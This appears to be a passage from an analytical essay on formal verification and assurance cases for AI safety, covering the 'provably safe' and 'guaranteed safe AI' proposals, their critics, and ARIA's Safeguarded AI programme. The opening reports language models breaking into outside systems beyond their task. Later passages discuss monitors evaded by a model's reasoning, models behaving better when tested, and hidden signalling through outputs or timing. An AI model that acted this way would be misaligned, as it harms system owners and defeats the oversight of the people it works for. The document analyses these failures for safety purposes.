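- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

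If somebody had proved beforehand that the agent can't damage any outside system, but had used a model with no outside systems in it, the theorem would have been true of the model and worthless as a guarantee about the actual exercise. A test that tried to reach an outside address from inside the exercise would probably have exposed the error in seconds.

Anthropic concludes that the language models also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it less plausible that the model was in a simulation, the attacks stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Closing the open connection would have prevented the damage without changing this disposition.

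Finding the incidents was also hard. A first search of about 141,000 records missed the fourth, which dated from January. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

### Judging the claim "this agent is verified"

These cases suggest seven questions for a buyer or regulator. The answers below are for a payment agent whose gatekeeper program holds the bank credentials.

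| Question | A useful answer | An answer that should worry the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Which property? | No money leaves without a valid approval for that invoice, and each approval works once | "The agent is safe" |
| Which model? | The channel may lose, duplicate or forge messages, and the language model may request anything | The language model follows its instructions |
| Which component? | The gatekeeper, in the exact version now on the server | "The agent" |
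| Which assumptions? | A written list | "None" |
| Who checked them? | For each one, a named person outside the proof team, with a method and a date | The people who wrote the proof, by reading it again |
| What is monitored? | The bank's own record of payments, compared each day with the approver's own record | The agent's log |
| What change voids the proof? | A new gatekeeper version, a new route to the money, or a new way of signing approvals | "Nothing" |

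The first three answers show what somebody has proved. If the seller can't give them, the buyer has no claim to assess. The fourth and fifth determine how much of the proof applies to the deployed system. The buyer should spend most of their time on these two, since a machine has already checked the proof itself. The last two are about keeping the result valid. A monitor should check the assumptions as well as the norm, for example by regularly trying to reach the bank from the language model's computer and confirming that the attempt fails.

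### What the assumptions add up to

Suppose the proof about the gatekeeper depends on five assumptions:

1. The gatekeeper is the only route to the money.
2. Nobody except the approver can sign an approval.
3. The bank carries out each transfer once, exactly as the gatekeeper sends it.
4. The program on the server behaves like the one in the proof.
5. The verifier has no bug that affects this proof.

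If each of the five assumptions is 99% likely to hold and they are independent, all five hold with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Improving the proof cannot raise that number. If they are not independent, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, 5 × 1% = 5%. In the most favourable case, they all fail together or not at all, and the chance of a failure is 1%.

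If an assumption is false, the proof no longer rules out an unapproved payment, but one may still never happen. So 95% is a lower limit on the probability that the norm holds. The limit falls quickly as the number of assumptions grows. With fifty independent assumptions, each 99% likely to hold, it is about 61%, and getting back to 95% would require each to be about 99.9% likely.

The weakest assumption usually matters most. If the first is only 80% likely and the other four stay at 99%, the chance that all five hold is about 77%, and a day spent looking for other routes to the money would help more than a stronger theorem. The 99% is a judgement, and perhaps too high. Kekatos and colleagues found three overlooked routes in a small simulation they had built themselves. For the fourth assumption, rounding alone may invalidate a proof about a network, and for the fifth, most of the tools in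 the 2026 competition for neural-network verifiers made at least one error.

Whether failures are independent matters little for a list of assumptions that all have to hold, but it matters a great deal for backups. Suppose the gatekeeper and a monitor that would catch the loss in time each fail with probability 1%. The probability that both fail is 0.01% if the failures are independent, but up to 1% if one cause can defeat both. Anthropic found such a common cause when it tested new monitors on the records of its incidents. A monitor that reads a language model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because that reasoning led the monitor, like the model, to treat the environment as simulated.

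### Assurance cases

A theorem cannot include statements such as "we are fairly sure that nobody else has the approver's key". Safety engineers put them in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The case divides a main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For the payment agent, a proof would support the claim that the gatekeeper enforces the approval rule. A failed break-in attempt by outside testers would support the claim that there is no other route to the money. To test the claim that the approver reads the invoices before consenting, the company could add a few fake ones and count how many are approved.

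The argument also has to list what would defeat each claim, so that reviewers know where to challenge it. Its weakness is that somebody has to judge whether the smaller claims together establish the main one, and no program can check that step.

A close current example is Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, which assesses the risk that this language model would work against the people relying on it, partly using tests of the model's behaviour. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review based on the unredacted report in March 2026. METR found the evidence generally clear but disagreed in several places about how strong the reasoning was. Its main objection was that the tests for misalignment may not be sensitive enough, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

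METR had earlier reviewed a pilot report on Claude Opus 4. One of the report's numbered claims was that the model can't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. The claim didn't specify which tasks counted as complex, and METR thought it didn't cover simple reasoning about misaligned goals or about being tested. The report's conclusions about how well monitoring works might therefore be overconfident. IronFleet's specification had the same kind of gap, and outsiders pointed out both.

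An assurance case also goes out of date. The incident with an early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, so METR could not consider it in March.

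## Proposals to make AI safe by proof, and the objections

Many claims in an assurance case rest on human judgement. Some researchers consider that too weak a basis for controlling AI systems more capable than people, and want to rely far more on proof. Their proposals go well beyond verifying a payment agent's approval rule, and people who use formal methods themselves have raised objections.

### Machines that demand a proof

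Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base *Provably safe systems* on the premise that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They want software to carry proofs of its own safety, and they want hardware, such as graphics processors, to run a program only after verifying its proof. For physical actions they propose "provable contracts", in which secure hardware inside a drone or a DNA synthesiser checks each action against a formal specification before the machine acts.

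They illustrate this with a terrorist group that wants to design, manufacture and release a deadly virus. The AI that designs molecules would produce only designs provably safe for humans. The synthesis machine and the drones meant to spread the virus would not operate without a proof of safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to discover algorithms and proofs, but not usually to be the software that people deploy, because the networks' inner workings seem too messy to verify. An AI would write what a network has learned as ordinary code, or extract it from the network by mechanistic interpretability. People would need to understand only the specification and the proof checker, not the proofs themselves. The checker can be very short, and one for the proof language MetaMath takes about 300 lines of Python.

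According to the paper's subtitle, this is the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human experts at any task). The argument for "only" uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying some axioms can be proved from them. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AGI may find it.

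If a system is finite and the axioms describe it completely, the lack of a safety proof does mean that an attack exists, because without one, a check of all reachable states would itself be a proof. This doesn't hold when the axioms leave something open. For example, if they don't state that every invoice has a different number, there is no proof that the payment agent never confuses two invoices. But if the numbers do all differ, there is no such confusion to exploit. A proof may also exist that nobody has found. The lack of a proof is therefore a reason to worry about a system, and a good one if the attacker is very capable, but it doesn't establish that an attack exists.

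### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. For the payment agent, it would cover the approver, the channel and the bank. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification in the world model.

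Each component can be more or less rigorous, so the paper grades them on separate scales:

| Component | Level 0 | A middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: causal models with probabilities, fully audited by human experts | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
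| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much it has not covered. At level 9, it gives a sound bound, meaning the true probability of failure is no higher than the stated one. An ordinary proof that something never happens counts as level 9, with a bound of zero. The gatekeeper that holds the payment agent's bank credentials could usefully combine a level 9 verifier with a level 3 specification, but a better verifier would not make up for anything the specification omits.

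Because of these bounds, the paper's "guarantee" is often weaker than a guarantee in the usual sense. It can be a statement such as "the probability of a blackout this year is at most 1%, if the world model is right". Dalrymple and colleagues also show that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an AI that provably meets the specification for n steps within the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

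If ε is one in a thousand, the formula gives 99% for ten steps, 90% for a hundred and 37% for a thousand. The formula assumes that ε is an upper limit on the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. The proof supplies everything in this calculation except ε, which somebody has to estimate.

When uncertainty comes without probabilities, a world model can list everything a person might do, and the specification must hold in each case. Similarly, the model of the payment agent allows for a forged message on the channel at any time, without specifying how often. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and intelligibly.

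Proponents also want a monitor that watches for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup system that can take over if it is. Switching off the AI isn't always safe. For example, a self-driving car would still need something to steer it to the side of the road.

### Three different things to prove

Both papers cover several kinds of proof, and much of the dispute comes from running them together.

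| What someone proves | Example for the payment agent | What the proof requires |
|---|---|---|
| The AI itself is safe | The language model never requests an unapproved payment, whatever it reads | A way to reason about billions of weights |
| What the AI produces is safe | Every program or transfer it proposes meets a specification before anyone uses it | A specification of acceptable outputs, and often a model of their effects |
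| The systems an AI could attack are secure | Nobody can get into the bank's computers without valid credentials | A specification of those computers, and a description of what attackers can do |

Securing the systems around an AI requires no knowledge of that AI. It also protects against AI systems that others built, including ones designed to do harm. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with this approach because a rule such as "no access without valid credentials" is easy to write down.

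Some AI outputs are harder to check than others. If an AI translates a program from C to Rust, the specification can require the new program to behave like the old one. Another example in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper is an AI that designs climate interventions, with a guarantee that they stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. That guarantee would need a world model of the climate and everything that depends on it.

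An output that passes the check might still contain a hidden message. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, suggests requiring the AI to prove also that its solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, so its choice would carry at most one bit of information. If instead 1,023 payment schedules were acceptable, choosing one of them or declining could carry ten bits. Few practical tasks have exactly one right answer, so Ammann also allows a looser limit on how much information the choice can carry. A commenter on the response added that the AI might signal through the time it takes to answer.

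### Proofs about symbols and landings on Mars

Ammann wrote partly in reply to Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson's basic objection is that proofs apply to symbols and rules, whereas AI threats happen in the physical world. The essay's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of certain internal faults. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

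Dickson adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%, a worthwhile improvement but far from a guarantee of landing.

In response, Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but denies that the model has to be exact. It only has to be a *sound overapproximation*, meaning it allows everything that could really happen and perhaps more. For example, a model that limits a temperature to below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. If it is correct and the equipment is safe at every temperature below 50, the proof applies to the real equipment.

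This is a good reply to the claim that proofs can't apply to the physical world. It relies on the same condition that lets a prohibition carry over from a model to a deployed system. But someone still has to establish that the real temperature stays below 50, which no proof inside the model can do. Ammann's example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann notes that it has no certified limit on its error. So the example is better evidence that simplified models are useful than that they are sound.

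There is also a trade-off, because a model that allows more possibilities is more likely to be sound but supports fewer proofs. For example, a model that allows every temperature is certainly sound, but it can't be used to prove anything about overheating. In a comment on Ammann's response, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library and attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, calls it "risible" to claim that sound and informative models of this kind are feasible, and describes the programme as "vaporware". The disagreement can't be settled in general. Engineers can often find limits that are both safe and informative for a bank connection or a power supply, but it is hard to think of any for a conversation with a stranger.

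Runtime monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model being right and the monitor checks whether it is. Hatfield-Dodds's further argument, that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, therefore goes too far. But it does show that the assurance for the whole system can't be a pure proof, since it depends partly on how quickly the monitor notices an error and whether the backup works.

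Dickson also accuses advocates of promising failure rates of zero. Ammann answers that many kinds of guarantee lie between certainty and a rough estimate. This is a fair defence of Dalrymple and colleagues, because their definition included probability bounds from the start. It is a weaker defence of Tegmark and Omohundro, whose argument relies on what an AI *cannot* do and who write that only mathematical proof provides absolutely trustable information.

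### What would a safe DNA synthesiser prove?

Dickson's next objection is that the worst threats are too complex to model. Predicting what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating the virus and the person's body for years. In 2022, a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the recorded talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) estimates that a DNA synthesiser with a proof that its output is safe for humans would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

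In reply, Ammann proposes a cautious test that avoids simulating a whole body. The test would model how each protein that a virus encodes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells. If none of these interactions lets the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect people. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the full system is beyond current capabilities.

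This meets the objection, because it replaces an impossible prediction with a much smaller one. But it narrows what "safe" means. Somebody might use DNA that doesn't encode a human virus to make a toxin or to attack crops. A proof that a sequence can't infect people would not cover those cases, and it would still depend on an accurate model of how proteins bind.

In a comment on Ammann's response, Omohundro describes a biosafety board that would draw up a list of permitted sequences and a machine that would provably refuse to make anything else. He writes that the proposal was "certainly" not for "some kind of automatic system" to determine which sequences are safe.

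Engineers could plausibly build such a machine, and it would be a great improvement on synthesisers that make whatever anyone orders. But offering it as a reply changes the claim. The 2023 paper describes a design AI that produces only what is provably safe for humans. The machine in Omohundro's comment makes only what is provably on a list, and the board judges, without proof, that the items on the list are safe. The machine also can't make a useful new sequence until the board has approved it.

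Dalrymple and colleagues' paper lists, as an easy early application, synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. It also describes an agent that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson's objection does not undermine the first application, but it seriously weakens the case for the second.

The same difference appears in software. A program can carry a proof that it behaves as designed, even under attack, but that proof does not show that the program harms nothing else. A commenter on Dickson's essay imagined a program whose series of ordinary requests happens to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To exclude this, a specification would have to describe everyone else's software, including its bugs.

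### Missing data, and who has to predict what

Even a perfect theory of physics needs data about the present state of the world before it can predict anything. Dickson points out that researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and that the map takes up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics.

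Ammann replies that only exact predictions need complete data, and that it is often enough to know that a quantity will stay below some limit. This works where small uncertainties stay small, but in chaotic systems they grow until the limits are too wide to be useful. Ammann accepts that the approach therefore suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It does not suit problems that depend on the actions of individual people, or chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify safety in. Those exclusions are sensible, but they rule out many of the dangers that motivated the proposals, such as an AI that uses language to manipulate its operators.

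Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general argument that good enough world models must be possible. They argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, which an AI can do only if the world is predictable enough to plan in. But a world could easily be predictable enough for an AI to plan a theft and still too complicated for a proof that theft is impossible. The thief needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every such plan, including those that rely on something the verifier has never heard of.

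Proponents also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it means that testing doesn't avoid the problem either, but making an assumption explicit doesn't make it more likely to hold.

### Has the problem been solved or moved?

Hatfield-Dodds also argues in the talk that a language model's weights are intractable to reason about, because there are so many of them and because the computer's arithmetic involves rounding.

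Ammann largely agrees, and so does Omohundro for the kind of network behind today's language models. Both would rely instead on a gatekeeper that lets through only outputs with a proof. Omohundro similarly answers people who cite undecidability by saying that engineers can design systems to be verifiable.

For payments, putting an unverified AI behind a verified gate answers the objection completely. But it gives up on proving that the AI itself is safe, so the name "guaranteed safe AI" is slightly misleading. The objection still applies to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to turn a network's knowledge into verified code. They expect no loss of performance, arguing that networks are special in how they learn, not in how they run. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. The proofs from interpretability so far cover toy transformers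 and small parts of larger networks, so they give the plan little support.

The other objection is that a world model only replaces the problem of showing that the AI is safe with the problem of showing that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Moving the problem can still be worthwhile. For the payment agent, moving it replaces "this language model will never be tricked into paying" with a few claims that are much easier to check, such as "the gatekeeper is the only route to the money". For an AI that gives medical advice, the world model would have to predict what patients do with the advice and how their bodies respond, which is no easier than judging the advice. So the objection is decisive in some domains and weak in others, depending on whether the new claims are simpler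 than the old one. Threat modelling isn't really a rival to formal verification, since nobody can write the specification without it.

Some of Ammann's other replies reduce what the verifier has to predict. In a *simplex* design, a capable but unverified controller runs the system, with a simpler controller as backup. The verifier has to show only that, over the next couple of steps, the backup could still bring the system to safety. If it can't, the backup takes over. This would suit a drone that can always land, but it helps less with a single irreversible step, such as a transfer to a fraudster, because the verifier has to identify the harm before that step.

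Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These can show that nobody has swapped or altered a machine since it left the factory, but buyers still have to trust that the factory built it to match the proof.

Finally, Hatfield-Dodds argues that building only tools that answer questions cannot keep AI harmless, because a user can repeatedly ask the tool which action to take next and carry it out automatically. Omohundro answers that an AI which accepts only formally specified problems, and returns only solutions with proofs, could solve any problem that people want solved. This assumes that people can specify all their problems formally. Another commenter rightly asked what share of economically valuable work could be specified this way, but the discussion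 produced no estimate. The proposal also requires everyone to use AI restricted in this way. Omohundro recognises this difficulty and worries that even AI small enough to run on a phone may become dangerous.

### How a funded programme changed course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of high-risk research, has paid for work on these ideas since mid-2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI can be economically useful under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers.

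In November 2025 the programme abandoned its machine-learning track, which would have funded a dedicated team to develop AI for this kind of work. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the director, explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so the abilities the team was supposed to develop would probably arrive anyway.

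Ammann has since become director, and the programme published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. Under it, the £18 million set aside for machine learning goes instead to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. According to the thesis, a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme is turning to making society more resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading candidate was a verified firewall for systems such as power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now connect over the open internet instead of dedicated wires.

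This approach has a precedent in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The proofs took so much work that the method didn't scale, and ARIA is betting that AI will make it scale.

The programme has shifted its proofs away from gatekeepers for powerful AI and towards the security of systems that such AI might attack. The stated reasons are faster AI progress than planned and political considerations, not a technical failure of the gatekeeper idea. Critics objected least to this new direction. Hatfield-Dodds was "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software, but insisted that it doesn't replace work on AI safety. Others in the discussion replied that secure computers would also make powerful AI systems harder to steal, which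 matters for safety whatever one thinks of alignment.

The 2026 thesis still includes larger goals, including verified control of energy and transport systems, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. In May 2026 its main demonstrations were still to come, so the charge that it was vaporware had not been settled. According to the thesis, how much the programme can gain from AI assistants depends on how aligned and reliable they are, although proof was supposed to reduce that dependence.

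### When proofs become cheap

The advocates Tegmark and Omohundro correctly predicted that AI would soon become far better at finding proofs, which looked doubtful in 2023. Dickson agreed that this progress was likely, but had doubts about the earlier steps of modelling the world and specifying what counts as harm.

An AI system at OpenAI produced the machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that Fortnow reported in October 2026. Xu (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the hypothesis, found the first version "completely unreadable". He and other experts prepared a clearer version before publication, and a working group plans one that people can read in full.

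This is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind, because an AI found a proof that experts couldn't read and a small program could still check it. But the conditions were unusually good, since the hypothesis has a short statement that mathematicians had agreed on for more than 25 years. Even so, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, people have to check what the formal statement behind a machine-checked proof means. A company that wants "no money leaves without informed consent" has no agreed statement to start from.

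Suppose that verifying the payment agent's gatekeeper takes a hundred days, ten for the specification and assumptions and ninety for the proof. If AI cuts the proof to one day, the project takes eleven days, and ten of them go to the specification and assumptions, which no proof checker can judge. Ammann's 2026 thesis also concludes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds tools that help people find gaps in both, and it doesn't intend to automate the modelling completely.

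Fast proofs can help with this work too. A company could ask an AI to prove twenty consequences of a draft specification, or find counterexamples to them, and then check whether any of the results look wrong. When a proof took months, nobody would have done that for a draft.

A weak specification also becomes more dangerous as AI gets better at finding proofs. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple observed that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. But a program that never pays anyone still satisfies the approval rule. As AI gets better at finding the easiest program that satisfies a formula, it will find programs like that more often, unless the formula rules them out.

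Assumptions about what is hard to compute need particular care. The gatekeeper accepts digitally signed approvals, and a proof that nobody can forge them usually assumes that some mathematical problem has no fast solution. An AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis overturned an assumption that researchers had relied on for decades. The refutation doesn't break such signatures. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), which still grows enormously with the size n of the problem. Nobody yet knows how to forge a signature, but forgery is not provably impossible in Tegmark and Omohundro's sense.
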